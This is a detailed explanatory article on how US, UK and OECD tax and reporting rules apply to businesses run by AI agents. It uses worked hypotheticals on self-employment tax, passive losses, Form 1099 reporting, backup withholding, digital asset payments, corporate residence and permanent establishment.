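Ana owes self-employment tax whether the AI agent counts as her tool or as her legal agent. The Treasury regulation in CustomsMobile's *Computation of net earnings from self-employment* covers a business that an individual carries on "either personally or through agents or employees", so she would have difficulty arguing that the tax doesn't apply because the agent did the work. The Social Security Administration has the same rule for calculating benefits.

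The regulation likewise counts an inactive partner's share of the profit as self-employment earnings, although Congress later exempted most of a limited partner's share. The tax depends on whose business it is, not how many hours the owner worked. Ben, who owns the single-member LLC in Case 3 and takes no part from month to month, would therefore owe about $14,130 of self-employment tax on its $100,000 profit. If a trust or estate carries on the business, however, the regulation excludes the income from the beneficiaries' self-employment earnings.

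Ana might argue that she owes no self-employment tax because she is too detached from the agent to be carrying on a business at all. If that were right, she would also lose her $30,000 of deductions under section 162. CustomsMobile's *Trade or business* gives the term the same meaning for self-employment tax as in that section, apart from listed exclusions such as those for certain religious workers.

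With no deductions and no self-employment tax, she would owe $13,170 of income tax on the $100,000, slightly less than the $14,343 she would owe in total as a business owner. This is because her costs are low. With costs of $40,000, she would owe less as a business owner, about $12,040. She cannot choose the lower figure, because the facts determine whether she has a business, and a regular profit from selling to the public is one of the clearest signs that she does.

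The UK reaches a similar result through National Insurance. A self-employed person pays 6% on profits between £12,570 and £50,270 and 2% above that. HMRC has taken the view since 2013 that even sleeping partners, who put in money but do no work, are liable.

### Passive losses count only human work

The passive loss rules, in section 469 of the Code, do depend on how much the owner works. Congress enacted them in 1986, mainly to stop people from sheltering their salaries with losses from businesses they had only invested in. An activity is passive if the taxpayer does not "materially participate" in it, meaning take part regularly, continuously and substantially. Losses from passive activities can offset only passive income. Unused losses carry forward, and an owner who sells the whole business to an unrelated buyer can normally deduct whatever losses remain.

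According to the Senate committee report on the 1986 law, quoted in a footnote to the *Aragona* judgment on GiftLaw, an owner who uses employees or contractors for the daily work can still qualify as materially participating in the business. But "the activities of such agents are not attributed to the taxpayer", so the owner must personally do enough work to qualify. An AI agent's work is even harder to count, because the regulations measure participation by the work individuals do.

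So the same sale can be part of a business that Ana carries on for self-employment tax purposes without counting as her participation under the passive loss rules. This is because the self-employment tax rules tax a business's profit to its owner, while the passive loss rules test whether the owner is more than an investor.

In a profitable year, it hardly matters whether Ana materially participates. In a bad year, she might take in $20,000, spend $30,000 and have a salary from another job. If she materially participates, the $10,000 loss reduces her taxable salary, which saves her $2,200 at a 22% tax rate. If she doesn't, she has to wait to deduct the loss.

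The regulations give her several ways to pass. She qualifies if she works more than 500 hours in the year, or if she works more than 100 hours and no other individual works more than she does. The second test is easier to meet when software replaces staff. If her contractors' $10,000 paid for 200 hours from one designer at $50 an hour, she would need at least 200 hours to pass that way. If it paid for 100 hours from each of two designers, 101 hours would be enough.

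Under another test, the owner's work must be substantially all the work that any individual did in the activity, with no minimum number of hours. An owner with no human helpers might pass on forty hours a year, because the agent's thousands of hours count neither as the owner's work nor as another individual's. The Treasury wrote this test in 1988, presumably with very small businesses in mind. The IRS could argue that forty hours is not "regular, continuous, and substantial", but its own regulation makes that argument difficult.

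The regulations generally don't count work that a person does as an investor, such as reading reports or reviewing the accounts, unless that person is also directly involved in daily management or operations. Ana should be able to count time spent correcting designs, dealing with clients and changing the agent's instructions. If she only checks the balance, she probably has no hours to count.

### Whose work counted in *Frank Aragona Trust*

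In 2014 the Tax Court had to decide whether a trust could perform work, or whether only a human being could. Frank Aragona set up the trust in 1979 to own and develop property in Michigan. After he died in 1981, his five children and an independent trustee ran it. Three of the children worked full time for Holiday Enterprises, an LLC owned by the trust and disregarded for income tax purposes. The LLC also employed about twenty other people. The trust deducted losses from its rental properties, and the IRS demanded $592,121 in additional tax over three years because it considered the losses passive.

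Rental activities are automatically passive unless the taxpayer qualifies for an exception for people in the property business. The exception requires "personal services", which the regulations define as work by an individual. The IRS argued that a trust cannot perform personal services because it is not an individual. The court held that the trustees' work as trustees could count as the trust's own, because a trust acts through its trustees and these trustees were individuals.

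The IRS then tried to exclude the work of the three children who did most of it, because they had done it as employees of the LLC. That would have left only a full-time dentist, a trustee whose disability prevented him from working, and a lawyer who attended occasional meetings. The court refused, because Michigan law required the children to act in the beneficiaries' interests even when they worked as employees. It therefore did not need to decide whether the work of the other twenty employees counted, and it left that question open.

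Judges and the IRS have disagreed about whose work counts as a trust's participation in a business. In the 2003 *Mattie Carter Trust* case, which concerned a ranch, a federal court in Texas counted the work of the trust's employees and legal agents as well as the trustee's, as *The IRS's Position on Material Participation by Trusts* explains. The IRS does not accept that decision. Akers (2014), in *Case Summaries Material Participation by Trusts, Frank Aragona Trust v. Commissioner*, describes an even stricter IRS ruling, under which a trustee's work as president of a business the trust owned did not count.

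A trust whose AI agent does everything would probably lose under any of these approaches. The trust in *Aragona* won because the court could look through it to the people doing its work. Even the Texas decision, the most generous of the three, counted people who had worked on the trust's behalf. If the trustee of an AI-run business only signs the annual return, no person is doing work in the business that a court could count.

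Passive status can increase a trust's tax even when the trust makes a profit, because passive business income is subject to the 3.8% net investment income tax. In 2026 that tax starts at about $16,000 of income for a trust, compared with $200,000 for an individual like Ana, who does not owe it on profit subject to self-employment tax. A trust that kept $100,000 of profit from an agent could owe about $3,190 more than one whose trustee worked in the business. This assumes the arrangement is an ordinary trust for tax purposes, which a business run for profit often is not. The IRS did not raise that objection against the Aragona family.

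### The 30 percent rule for Americans abroad

The United States taxes its citizens wherever they live, but section 911 lets those who live and work abroad exclude some of their earned income. The limit for 2026 is $132,900, according to the financial services company Carry. Ana could exclude her whole profit from income tax if she moved to Lisbon and met the residence conditions, and if all of the profit was earned income.

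Ana's $70,000 profit may not all be earned income. When the owner's services and capital are both material in producing a business's income, earned income is limited to reasonable pay for the owner's services and cannot exceed 30% of the owner's share of the net profit. Ana's earned income would then be at most $21,000. The remaining profit, at least $49,000, would still be subject to US income tax, though she might get a credit for Portuguese tax on it.

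Whether an AI agent is "capital" is an open question. Capital has traditionally meant things like stock, machinery and buildings, in which the owner has invested a substantial amount. Ana owns almost nothing like that. She rents access to a model for $12,000 a year. If that is a service, as the KPMG analysis suggests, it looks more like paying an assistant than buying a machine, and the 30% limit would not apply. An owner who had spent $300,000 on servers to run a model at home would have a much weaker case for avoiding the limit.

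The IRS can also argue, without relying on capital, that earned income means pay for services the taxpayer personally performed, and that Ana performed few. A Treasury regulation for a now-repealed limit on tax rates supports Ana. It treated all of a professional's fees as earned, even if assistants did all the work, as long as the clients were the professional's own and held the professional responsible. Ana's clients are likewise her own and hold her responsible. But the regulation was written for doctors and lawyers with human assistants, and a court could well decide that it doesn't extend to a designer whose AI agent does the design work.

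Ana would still owe self-employment tax if she won that argument. The Treasury regulation in CustomsMobile, last amended in 1974, still leaves income excluded under section 911 out of self-employment earnings, but the statute has since changed. The Social Security Administration's version of the rule makes an exception for Americans with businesses abroad and counts their excluded profit. Ana would owe the $9,891 unless a social security agreement between the two countries put her in the foreign system.

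### Ana's bill, and how a company would change it

If Ana stays in the United States and all $30,000 is deductible, she starts with a profit of $70,000. She subtracts half her self-employment tax, $4,946, which leaves $65,054. She then subtracts the standard deduction. The IRS (2025) set it at $32,200 for married couples for 2026, and a single person gets half of that, $16,100. This leaves $48,954. She can then take the deduction for business income, which for her is 20% of that amount, or $9,791. Her taxable income is $39,163.

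She owes income tax of 10% on the first $12,400 and 12% on the rest, a total of $4,452. With self-employment tax of $9,891, her bill comes to $14,343, or about 20% of her profit. More than two thirds of the bill is self-employment tax, which she owes because the agent's business is treated as hers.

| How Ana runs the business | Self-employment or payroll tax | Income tax | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
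| In her own name | $9,891 | $4,452 | $14,343 |
| In her own name, if no self-employment tax applied | $0 | $4,926 | $4,926 |
| Corporation paying 21%, no salary | $0 | $14,700 | $14,700 |
| S corporation paying her a $10,000 salary | $1,530 | $4,853 | $6,383 |

The second row is only for comparison, because no rule gives Ana that result. Her income tax is slightly higher there because she no longer has half the self-employment tax to deduct.

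The ordinary corporation in the third row pays 21% of $70,000 in tax and has $55,300 left. If it distributes all of that and Ana has no other income, she owes nothing more, because the tax rate on most dividends is 0% for people with taxable income as low as hers. If she also had a good salary from another job, she would probably owe 15% of the dividend, or $8,295, and the total tax would rise to $22,995.

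An S corporation is a corporation whose shareholders have elected to report its profit on their own returns. They owe no self-employment tax on their shares of the profit, but a shareholder who works for the company must receive a reasonable salary, on which the company and the shareholder both owe payroll tax. This gives owners a reason to keep the salary low, but the IRS can treat other payments to them as wages if the salary is unreasonably low.

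The agent's work may help Ana here. In its guidance on reasonable salaries, the IRS looks at whether the company's receipts come from the shareholder's own services, other employees, or capital and equipment. If she spends four hours a week supervising an agent that does the rest, $10,000 might be a fair salary, and the S corporation would save her almost $8,000 a year before the cost of running it. The IRS could reply that customers pay for her taste and her judgement about clients, and that a designer with her skills would expect a far higher salary. No court appears to have decided how much of an AI agent's output belongs in its owner's salary.

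## Reporting and withholding when the payee or payer is software

Ana's tax bill of $14,343 is correct only if she reports all of the $100,000 that her agent took in. To check such income, the IRS relies heavily on information returns, which are forms where payers and payment companies state what they paid and to whom. The IRS matches each form to the recipient's tax return by name and taxpayer identification number. The number is normally a Social Security number for a person and an employer identification number for a company. Software can get neither, and a company applying for its number must name a human who controls the company.

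A form reporting an agent's earnings therefore has to name the agent's owner, which a payer cannot do if it has only a wallet address.

### Forms and thresholds

The IRS's *Instructions for Forms 1099-MISC and 1099-NEC* (2026) require a business to report what it pays a non-employee for services once the total reaches $2,000 in a calendar year. The 2025 tax law raised this minimum from $600 for payments made from 2026, and the minimum may rise with inflation from 2027. The same law retroactively cancelled a lower threshold that Congress had set in 2021 for payment apps and online marketplaces, according to the IRS's *Form 1099-K FAQs* (2025).

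| Form | Payments covered | Who files | Minimum per payee in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1099-NEC | Services by non-employees | The business that pays | $2,000 |
| 1099-MISC | Rent, royalties and various other income | The business that pays | $2,000 for most types, $10 for royalties |
| 1099-K | Card payments | The company that settles the payment | None |
| 1099-K | Sales through an app or marketplace | The app or marketplace | More than $20,000 and more than 200 transactions |

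An agent can stay below the app threshold without trying to. At $200 a logo, Ana's $100,000 comes from 500 sales. One payment app handling them all would have to file a form, but if three apps handled about 167 each, none would have to file under federal law. Some states set lower thresholds. An agent that sells data at five cents a request could make 300,000 sales through one app and still bring in only $15,000. Ana owes the same tax however many apps handle her sales, because income is taxable whether or not anyone files a form.

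The UK has no general counterpart to Form 1099-NEC, but since 2024 digital platforms have had to report many sellers' earnings to HMRC under rules designed by the OECD. The rules cover "personal services", defined as work performed by one or more individuals. A platform could argue that this definition excludes a design made solely by an AI agent.

### One payment, step by step

Suppose a furniture company pays $5,000 by bank transfer for designs from Ana's agent. Before paying, the company should ask for the payee's name and taxpayer identification number, on Form W-9 for a US person or a version of Form W-8 for a foreign one. The agent can fill in the W-9, but with Ana's details. Under draft instructions the IRS published in January 2026, the payee or someone authorized to sign for the payee signs the form under penalties of perjury. KPMG (2026) reported that the revised form was still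 a draft in May.

Some W-9s do not need a signature, so the agent may sometimes be able to simply pass on Ana's taxpayer identification number. When a form needs a signature, the IRS's *General Instructions for Certain Information Returns* (2026) require an online system to make reasonably certain that the person submitting the form is the person it names, and that person's electronic signature must be the last entry. An agent that logs in with Ana's password and clicks "sign" would defeat the purpose of both requirements.

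Ben's agent in Case 3 could make a different mistake on the W-9. Ben's single-member LLC is a disregarded entity, so the form should have his name on the first line, the LLC's name on the second, and his taxpayer identification number. An agent working from the company's bank documents might well enter the LLC's number instead.

After the end of the year, the furniture company files Form 1099-NEC for $5,000 and sends Ana a copy. Both are due by January 31, or the next business day if that falls on a weekend. The company should file even though no person made the designs, because it paid Ana for design services. The IRS's conditions concern who received the money, whether it was for services, whether the payer was acting in the course of business, and how much it paid.

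A business customer that paid royalties to license Ana's designs would use Form 1099-MISC, and the reporting minimum would be only $10. The business would usually file nothing if Ana sold through a corporation. A private customer who buys a logo for a birthday card does not file either.

If the agent provides no taxpayer number, the company must apply backup withholding by sending 24% of the payment to the IRS. On $5,000 this is $1,200, leaving $3,800 for Ana. For some investment income, a payee who has applied for a number has 60 days to supply it, but this grace period doesn't apply to pay for services. A company that pays Ana the full $5,000 may become liable for the $1,200.

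Ana can claim the $1,200 as a credit on her tax return, but if the payee is an unowned agent, nobody can claim it. An agent that releases its work only after full payment might also treat the $3,800 as an underpayment and keep the designs. An owner can avoid the withholding by giving the agent a valid W-9 to send with its first invoice.

A payer with no documents must follow presumption rules to decide whether to treat the payee as American or foreign, and as an individual or some type of entity. For payments through certain foreign intermediaries, the IRS tells payers to write "unknown recipient" on Form 1099 and name the intermediary on the next line. That instruction doesn't cover a payment sent directly to an anonymous wallet, because there is no intermediary.

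### When the form names the wrong person

The IRS calls a person a nominee if they are named on a form but hold the money for somebody else. A nominee must file another form of the same type, listing the nominee as payer and the real owner as recipient, and send the owner a copy. Spouses do not have to do this for each other.

Suppose the user is the seller in Case 2, but the client pays $10,000 to the deployer, an unincorporated business. The deployer keeps $3,000 to cover its fee and the cost of the model, and passes on $7,000 to the user. The client's form shows $10,000 of income for the deployer. Unless the deployer files a nominee return, the IRS will expect the deployer to report that income on its tax return, and may not know that the user earned anything.

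The nominee return should probably show $10,000, not $7,000. The IRS instructions require a literary agent to report an author's royalties before commission, which matches the rule in *Banks*. If the deployer were a corporation, the client would normally file no form. The IRS would then learn about the user's income only if the deployer had to report it itself, for example as a marketplace.

### When an agent pays a person

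Ana's agent also spends $10,000 a year on human contractors. Ana is the payer because the agent hires them for her business with her money, so she must file a Form 1099-NEC for each contractor who receives $2,000 or more from her during the year. She doesn't report payments made by card or through a marketplace that settles them, because those belong on Form 1099-K. She also doesn't report payments to a cleaner the agent hires for her home, because those are personal.

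The deployer can be the payer even when the money is Ana's. Under the IRS instructions, someone who pays on another person's behalf must file if they manage or oversee the payment or have a significant economic interest in it. The IRS gives the example of a bank that finances a building project and supervises payments to the contractors. A deployer whose staff or systems check the contractors' work and approve each payment looks much like that bank, but one that only supplies software for Ana to configure and run does not. Many services will fall between the two, so the contract should state who files.

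The $2,000 minimum applies to the year's total for each payee, so an owner with several agents can reach it even if no single agent does. Suppose Ana's design agent pays an illustrator $900, her marketing agent pays the same illustrator $700, and a third agent pays $600. Ana has paid $2,200 and must file. Payments by an LLC that she alone owns probably count too if it is a disregarded entity, because she files its forms under her own name and number.

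If nobody had collected the illustrator's number, Ana should probably have withheld 24% of the third payment, or $144. She could easily miss this if each agent keeps its own records, especially if the illustrator uses a different username or wallet for each job. The simplest solution is to keep one shared list of payees and require each agent to get a W-9 or W-8 before paying anyone new. The IRS also lets payers check names and numbers against its records before they file.

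The IRS charges a penalty for each missing or incorrect form. It waives penalties for reasonable cause, but the payer generally has to show that the failure was beyond their control or that there were significant mitigating factors, and that they acted responsibly before and after it. An owner who let several agents hire people without any shared records would have trouble showing that.

### Payments in digital money

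Form 1099-DA reports the sale of digital assets such as stablecoins, not their receipt. If a customer sends $500 in stablecoins to an agent's wallet, nobody files a Form 1099-DA to report that the agent's owner earned $500. A form may follow months later if the owner sells the stablecoins for dollars through an exchange.

Brokers are responsible for filing. The Tax Adviser's *Digital asset transactions* explains that these include exchanges and wallet companies that hold customers' assets. The IRS's *Instructions for Form 1099-DA* exclude companies that only supply hardware or software with which users control their own keys. Under an optional simplified method for stablecoins, an exchange reports nothing if a customer's qualifying sales total $10,000 or less in the year. A company that processes payments in digital assets has a separate $600 minimum. Until 2027, brokers don't have to apply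 backup withholding to digital asset sales, which would take 24% of the proceeds from a seller who hasn't provided a taxpayer number.

The IRS's *Gross Proceeds Reporting by Brokers* (2024), a rule published that December, extended the reporting duty to businesses that give users access to decentralized exchanges, where people trade without handing their tokens to an intermediary. Congress voted to overturn the rule, and the president signed the repeal in April 2025. The IRS (2025) removed the text from its regulations in July. An agent that trades through a decentralized exchange from its own wallet may therefore make thousands of taxable trades without anyone filing a form.

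In other countries, the OECD's Crypto-Asset Reporting Framework (CARF) requires digital-asset exchanges and similar firms to identify their customers and report their transactions to the local tax authority, which sends the data to each customer's country of residence. *Understanding CARF*, a guide from the accounting firm Withum, reports that more than 75 jurisdictions had committed to CARF by December 2025, with data collection starting in January 2026. The EU's version, the DAC8 directive, has also applied since January 2026, and member states are due to exchange the first data by the end of September 2027. The UK began collecting data in January 2026 as well.

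The United States has not yet joined the OECD's Crypto-Asset Reporting Framework (CARF). Forbes' *Offshore Crypto* (2025) reported that the country intended to implement it by 2029 and that the Treasury had sent proposed regulations to the White House for review. In April, Bloomberg Law's *Business Input on US Treasury Crypto Rules to Inform OECD Tweaks* (2026) reported that the OECD was still waiting for the proposed regulations. EY (2025) notes that joining would give the IRS data about Americans' accounts abroad. CARF also requires firms to identify the people who control certain entities, which The Tax Adviser describes as a difficulty for the United States. Identifying those people would be even harder when a company has no members and an AI agent runs its business.

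Neither system covers a direct transfer between two wallets that their users control, because no intermediary takes part. If the sender is an American business paying for services, it must still file Form 1099-NEC for payments of $2,000 or more, valued in dollars on the day of payment. If the sender is a consumer or a foreign business with no US filing duty, there may be no form. The agent's owner must report the income either way. Individuals must also state on Form 1040 whether they received digital assets as payment during the year, and Ana would have to answer yes even if her agent had received the money without her noticing.

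### Identity in payment systems for agents

Card networks, payment firms and crypto companies have published systems for agents that buy things. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, records the user's consent in digitally signed "mandates", which set out what the agent may buy and what it agreed to pay. Stripe and OpenAI's Agentic Commerce Protocol uses a payment token that works only for one seller and up to a set amount. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol has agents sign their web requests so that shops can tell them apart from malicious bots. Mastercard's Agent Pay gives agents tokens in place of card numbers.

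All four are mainly meant to prove that the buyer agreed to a purchase or that the agent is genuine. A tax authority needs the seller's identity, but as first published, none of the four included the seller's taxpayer number in the payment message. That matters little for card sales, because the company that opened the seller's merchant account should already have the name and number and will file Form 1099-K. The mandates could still help the buyer, because a signed record that Ana authorised a purchase is useful evidence for a deduction.

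Coinbase's x402 payment protocol, launched in May 2025, works without cards or merchant accounts. Coinbase advertises the lack of accounts as an advantage, and for very small purchases it is one. A website answers an agent's request with a price and a wallet address. The agent signs a stablecoin transfer and sends it with a second request, and the website then supplies the data or service. The signed message contains the two wallet addresses, the amount, a time limit and a number that prevents reuse, but no names, so a tax authority would need other evidence to connect either address to a person.

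A company called a facilitator often checks the signature and submits the transfer to the blockchain, but it probably has no duty to report the payment. The IRS's *Form 1099-K frequently asked questions* (2025) describe a payment network as having a central organisation that holds accounts for many unrelated sellers, agrees to settle their sales and guarantees payment. The IRS says an automated clearing house, which passes bank payments between buyers and sellers, does not qualify, partly because it has no contract with the sellers. A facilitator that only submits signed transfers is in a similar position.

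Form 1099-DA would report the buyer's disposal of the stablecoins, not the seller's income. A typical x402 facilitator also would not count as a payment processor under the form's rules, because a processor has to receive digital assets from one party and pay the other, and the facilitator never holds the money. But a marketplace that collects money for hundreds of agents' owners and guarantees to pay them could well have to file Form 1099-K, whichever technology it uses to move the money.

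Payers must keep the Social Security numbers they collect on W-9s confidential, so adding one to every payment message would be a bad solution, particularly on a public blockchain. It would be safer for a payment firm to check the owner's W-9 once and attach a private reference to the wallet. The firm could then use the reference to identify the owner when a form is due.

### Records and signs of trouble

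Since the forms can miss so much, owners need their own records. For each payment, an owner should keep the invoice and record the date, the dollar value at the time, the other party's name and the agent involved. For digital assets, the owner also needs the wallet addresses, the transaction identifier and the cost of whatever the agent spent or sold. Spending tokens counts as disposing of them, so an agent that makes 10,000 small token payments a year creates 10,000 disposals to account for, even if the gain on each is close to zero. The owner should store the records outside the agent, because they may delete it or lose access to the platform that runs it.

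Ana can then compare her records with the forms. Suppose her customers paid as follows:

| How customers paid | Received | Reported on forms |
|---|---|---|
| Card | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Bank transfer, from businesses paying $2,000 or more | $14,000 | $14,000 |
| Bank transfer, from everyone else | $11,000 | $0 |
| Stablecoins, from private customers | $15,000 | $0 |
| Total | $100,000 | $74,000 |

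If Ana added up her forms, she would leave out $26,000 of income. Extra forms could hide most of this gap. Suppose a client who paid $5,000 by card also sends her a Form 1099-NEC for it by mistake, and an exchange reports $15,000 of proceeds when she sells the stablecoins. The forms would then add up to $94,000, close to the right total, but $5,000 of that is a duplicate and $15,000 is sale proceeds rather than the original income.

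Double reporting is a particular risk when a form is new. The Tax Adviser's *Navigating the Form 1099-DA reporting maze* warned that brokers might report the same proceeds twice when a creator makes the first sale of a non-fungible token (a unique digital item). The IRS had explained the correct method in its online answers but left it out of the form's instructions, which now include it. If a form is wrong, Ana should keep the card record that shows the duplicate and ask the filer to correct the form.

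A correct form can also differ from the owner's records. Form 1099-K shows payments before fees and refunds are subtracted, so if the payment company kept $2,000 of the $60,000 as fees, the form would show $60,000 and Ana's bank statements would show $58,000. She should report the full $60,000 and deduct the fees.

If a payee's name or number is wrong, the IRS notifies the payer, who must ask the payee to correct the details and, if they remain wrong, start backup withholding within 30 business days. If Ben's agent gave every customer the LLC's number, he might first notice the mistake when several of them began to withhold 24%. The agent could make this worse if it filed the customers' letters asking for a correction as routine correspondence.

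The stablecoin sale needs more care because the exchange may not report a cost basis, the amount the owner subtracts from the sale price to find the gain. *Tax Folks Update*, from the law firm Foster Swift Collins & Smith, warned that most forms for 2025 would omit it. From 2026, brokers must generally report it, but only for assets a customer acquired after 2025 in an account with the broker and kept there. The stablecoins Ana's agent earned in its own wallet do not qualify, and an exchange that uses the simplified method for stablecoins can omit the basis anyway.

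Ana's basis in the stablecoins is $15,000 because she included that amount in her business income when the agent received them, so she has no gain when she sells them for $15,000. If she cannot prove the basis, the IRS could treat the whole $15,000 as gain, and she would owe tax on the same money twice.

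## Deciding which country may tax the profit

If Ana, her clients and her agent's servers are not all in one country, several countries may try to tax the same profit. In a variant of Case 2, Dina, who lives in London, forms a Dutch company whose AI agent translates documents. The agent runs on servers in the United States, and all its customers are in India. The company takes in $1 million a year, spends $400,000 and has no employees. A professional director in Amsterdam signs its papers.

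The $600,000 profit belongs to the company because the company made the contracts. Which countries may tax the profit depends on where the company is resident, whether it has a permanent establishment in another country, and where its income arises.

### Where a company is managed if software decides

A company normally owes tax on its profit in the country where it is resident. The United States determines residence only by where the company was formed. The UK has treated companies incorporated there as resident since 1988, according to HMRC's *INTM120200*. The UK also treats a foreign company as resident if its "central management and control" is there. Dina's company is resident in the Netherlands because she formed it under Dutch law, but it could also be resident in the UK.

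The UK test comes from *De Beers v Howe* (1906), which Lord Justice Newey summarised in the Court of Appeal's *HMRC v Development Securities plc & others* (2020). De Beers had its head office in South Africa, where it mined diamonds and sold them for delivery. But most of its directors lived in England, and the directors met in London to decide the big questions, such as how to use the profits and whom to appoint as directors. The House of Lords held that the company was resident in the UK. In *Unit Construction v Bullock* (1959), a parent company in London ran three Kenyan companies while their boards stood aside. The Lords held that the three companies were also UK resident, although their rules gave the parent's board no authority to manage them.

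It is harder to decide where a company is resident when its directors sign what others put in front of them. In *Wood v Holden* (2006), a Dutch company bought shares for £23.7 million under a plan devised by its owners' accountants, and sold them three months later for almost £30.8 million. Its managing director, a company in the ABN AMRO banking group, signed the documents as everyone expected. The Court of Appeal held that the company was resident in the Netherlands because the managing director had made the decisions and nobody had dictated them. The first judge in the case accepted that the answer might differ if directors "sign documents mindlessly, without even thinking what the documents are".

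A tax tribunal turned that remark into a scale in *Laerstate BV v HMRC* (2009), which is free to read on BAILII. At the bottom, directors sign an agreement that someone has opened at the signature page. A little higher, they know they are selling shares but have no idea whether the price is sensible. They haven't decided anything in either case. Once they have the minimum information needed to choose, and do choose, the decision is theirs, even if a careful director would have asked for more.

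Laerstate was a Dutch company owned by Dieter Bock, the chief executive of the conglomerate Lonrho. He resigned as a director in August 1996, leaving a Dutch colleague as the only director. Shortly afterwards, Laerstate exercised an option to sell its Lonrho shares for about £258 million. The tribunal held that the company was UK resident both before and after the resignation, because Bock kept making the decisions in the UK and his colleague only signed the documents.

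It is still hard to tell when a subsidiary has given up control to its parent. A British property group set up three Jersey companies to buy assets for more than they were worth. The first tribunal found that the Jersey directors had agreed to carry out the group's plan as long as it was lawful, and held that the companies were UK resident. The Upper Tribunal reversed this in *Development Securities v HMRC* (2019), reasoning that a subsidiary can follow its parent's instructions without giving up control. The Court of Appeal restored the original result a year later.

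None of these cases involved software, but they cover much of what the director in Amsterdam does. Suppose the agent proposes to cut prices by 20% and sends him a page of sales figures. He makes a decision in the Netherlands if he reads the page and approves the cut, but he decides nothing if he approves forty such proposals in five minutes without opening them. In *Unit Construction* and *Laerstate*, the judges could identify the people who had really decided. When the director approves a price cut unread, only software has chosen the price, and the case law on outsiders who dictate to a board defines an outsider as "a person".

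HMRC's best argument would be that Dina controls the company. Under HMRC's *INTM120060*, residence depends on the highest level of control, which a single shareholder can exercise. The agent's decisions about prices and suppliers resemble the running of De Beers' mines, while setting the agent's goals, deciding what happens to the profits and choosing the director are more like the work of De Beers' London board. If Dina does these last three things from London, the company is probably UK resident.

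That argument weakens if she has not touched the agent for three years, because central management might then be nowhere. One of the judges in *Unit Construction* raised this possibility when he said that if he ignored the real managers in London, he would find "a company without any central management at all". HMRC accepts that some companies have no single seat of management and that the courts have set no general rule for them. Dina's company would still be subject to tax, because it would remain resident in the Netherlands.

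Server location is a poor substitute for a place of management, because an operator can move a program to another country in minutes. The *Laerstate* tribunal noted that a company's residence does not change each time someone makes a decision in a different place. Legislators could adopt another test, such as the residence rule for AI systems that the tax scholar Lucas de Lima Carvalho has proposed.

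If the UK and the Netherlands both treat the company as resident, a tax treaty has to break the tie. Many older treaties use the "place of effective management", where people in substance make the key decisions for the whole business. Ross Martin's *Ex director control shifts corporate residency* reports that this place was also the UK in *Laerstate*. Hungary also considers where the chief executive and other senior executives usually work, which would not help if a company has no executives. Since 2017 the OECD's model treaty has instead left the two tax authorities to agree on an answer. If they cannot agree, the company may lose the treaty's protection and owe tax on the same profit in both countries.

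### Servers without staff

A treaty normally lets a country tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a permanent establishment there. In most treaties, which follow the OECD model, this is usually a fixed place through which the company carries on its business. Under the OECD's Commentary, which courts and tax authorities use to interpret treaties, a machine can be enough. A company that installs vending machines abroad and operates them itself can have a permanent establishment, while one that only leases the machines to someone else normally does not.

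The OECD extended this reasoning to computers around 2000. San José State University summarises a 1999 draft under which automated equipment could be a permanent establishment even if nobody had to be on site to operate it. Under the consensus the OECD reached in 2001, a website cannot be a permanent establishment by itself, and paying another firm to host a website typically does not create one. A server can be one if it is at the company's disposal, it stays in one place for long enough, and the work done there is significant and a core part of the business.

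Dina's agent agrees the price, translates the document and takes the payment on the servers where it runs, so nearly all of the company's core work happens there. If the company leased a particular machine in Virginia and operated it for several years, the United States could argue that the company had a permanent establishment there. But the company buys hosting from a cloud provider, which decides which machine runs the agent, so the company probably has no permanent establishment. The model provider's computers are not at the company's disposal either. The result depends on how the company buys computing power, so a permanent establishment is easy to avoid.

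Not all countries accept the OECD's position. HMRC considers that a server, alone or together with websites, cannot be a permanent establishment of an online business, and the UK has recorded its disagreement in the Commentary. India goes further than the OECD and considers that even a website can be a permanent establishment in some circumstances. The OECD later considered excluding servers, or all activity without human intervention, from the definition, but it kept both.

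Even if a server is a permanent establishment, the country where it stands may tax only the profit attributable to it. The OECD's method relies heavily on where people make the important decisions about assets and risks, so it attributes little profit to a server with no staff. If running the server cost $100,000 and the United States allowed a 10% margin on that cost, the United States would tax $10,000 of the $600,000 profit. The method makes sense if people elsewhere earned the rest, but when hardly anyone works in the business, the country of residence gets to tax the other $590,000 more or less by default.

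### Why an AI agent is not a dependent agent

Under the OECD model, a company also has a permanent establishment in a country if someone acting for it there habitually concludes its contracts, or plays the main part in winning contracts that it routinely approves unchanged. An independent firm that acts for the company in the ordinary course of its own business does not create one. If Dina hired a salesman in Mumbai to agree terms with customers, India could tax the profit attributable to his work.

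Her AI agent can agree the same terms without giving India that right. The rule requires the agent to be a "person", which the model defines to include an individual, a company and any other body of persons. Under the Commentary, a website cannot be a dependent agent because it does not meet this definition, and the same reasoning applies to an AI agent. The firm that hosts the AI agent is also unlikely to qualify, because under the 2001 consensus an internet service provider is a dependent agent only in very unusual circumstances.

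India might have a stronger claim to tax the profit if an Indian company ran the AI agent for Dina's company. The Indian company is a person, and it could well be a dependent agent if it took instructions from Dina's company during the work, as Yorkville did in *YA Global*.

The UN's model treaty gives more taxing rights than the OECD's to the countries where foreign companies do business. One of the main differences is that, under the UN treaty, a company has a permanent establishment if it provides services in a country through "employees or other personnel" for more than 183 days (United Nations, 2019). Software is not personnel, so an AI agent could serve Indian customers every day of the year without meeting this test.

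### The 2025 update and Dina's flat

The OECD updated its model and Commentary in November 2025. One of the main changes listed by the OECD (2025) could affect Dina. It covers people who work from home in a different country from the company. Their home is generally not the company's place of business if they do less than half of their work for the company there. If they do half or more, the answer depends mostly on whether the company has a commercial reason for them to be in that country, such as meeting customers. None of the main changes listed concerns servers or automated equipment.

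The analysis differs when one person conducts all or most of the business. In the Commentary's example, a consultant runs her own firm mostly from a home office abroad, and that office is a place of business of the firm. Suppose Dina spends three hours a week at home in London changing the agent's instructions. That is nearly all the human work in the business, so even if the company is not UK resident, HMRC could argue that the company has a permanent establishment in her flat.

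Under another test in the Commentary, Dina could argue that three hours a week is too "intermittent or incidental" to count. This is a fair argument, because the consultant in the example does most of her firm's work, while Dina does very little of hers. But more profit is at stake than with the server, because the OECD's method attributes profit based on human decisions, and Dina makes nearly all of them.

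### Source and the proposed cloud formula

A treaty only limits taxes that a country already charges under its own law. US law taxes foreign companies largely according to the source of their income, and income from services has its source where the company performs them. In *Piedras Negras Broadcasting* (1941), a radio station in Mexico broadcast mainly to American listeners and earned almost all its income from American advertisers. Its income was still foreign, because its staff and equipment were in Mexico.

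It is harder to say where software performs a service. *Can AI be taxed?* (Jones and Cohen, 2020) suggested that AI is so fluid that its income might have no source in any country. That seems exaggerated for an agent like Dina's, which has to run on physical computers, but those computers may be in several countries.

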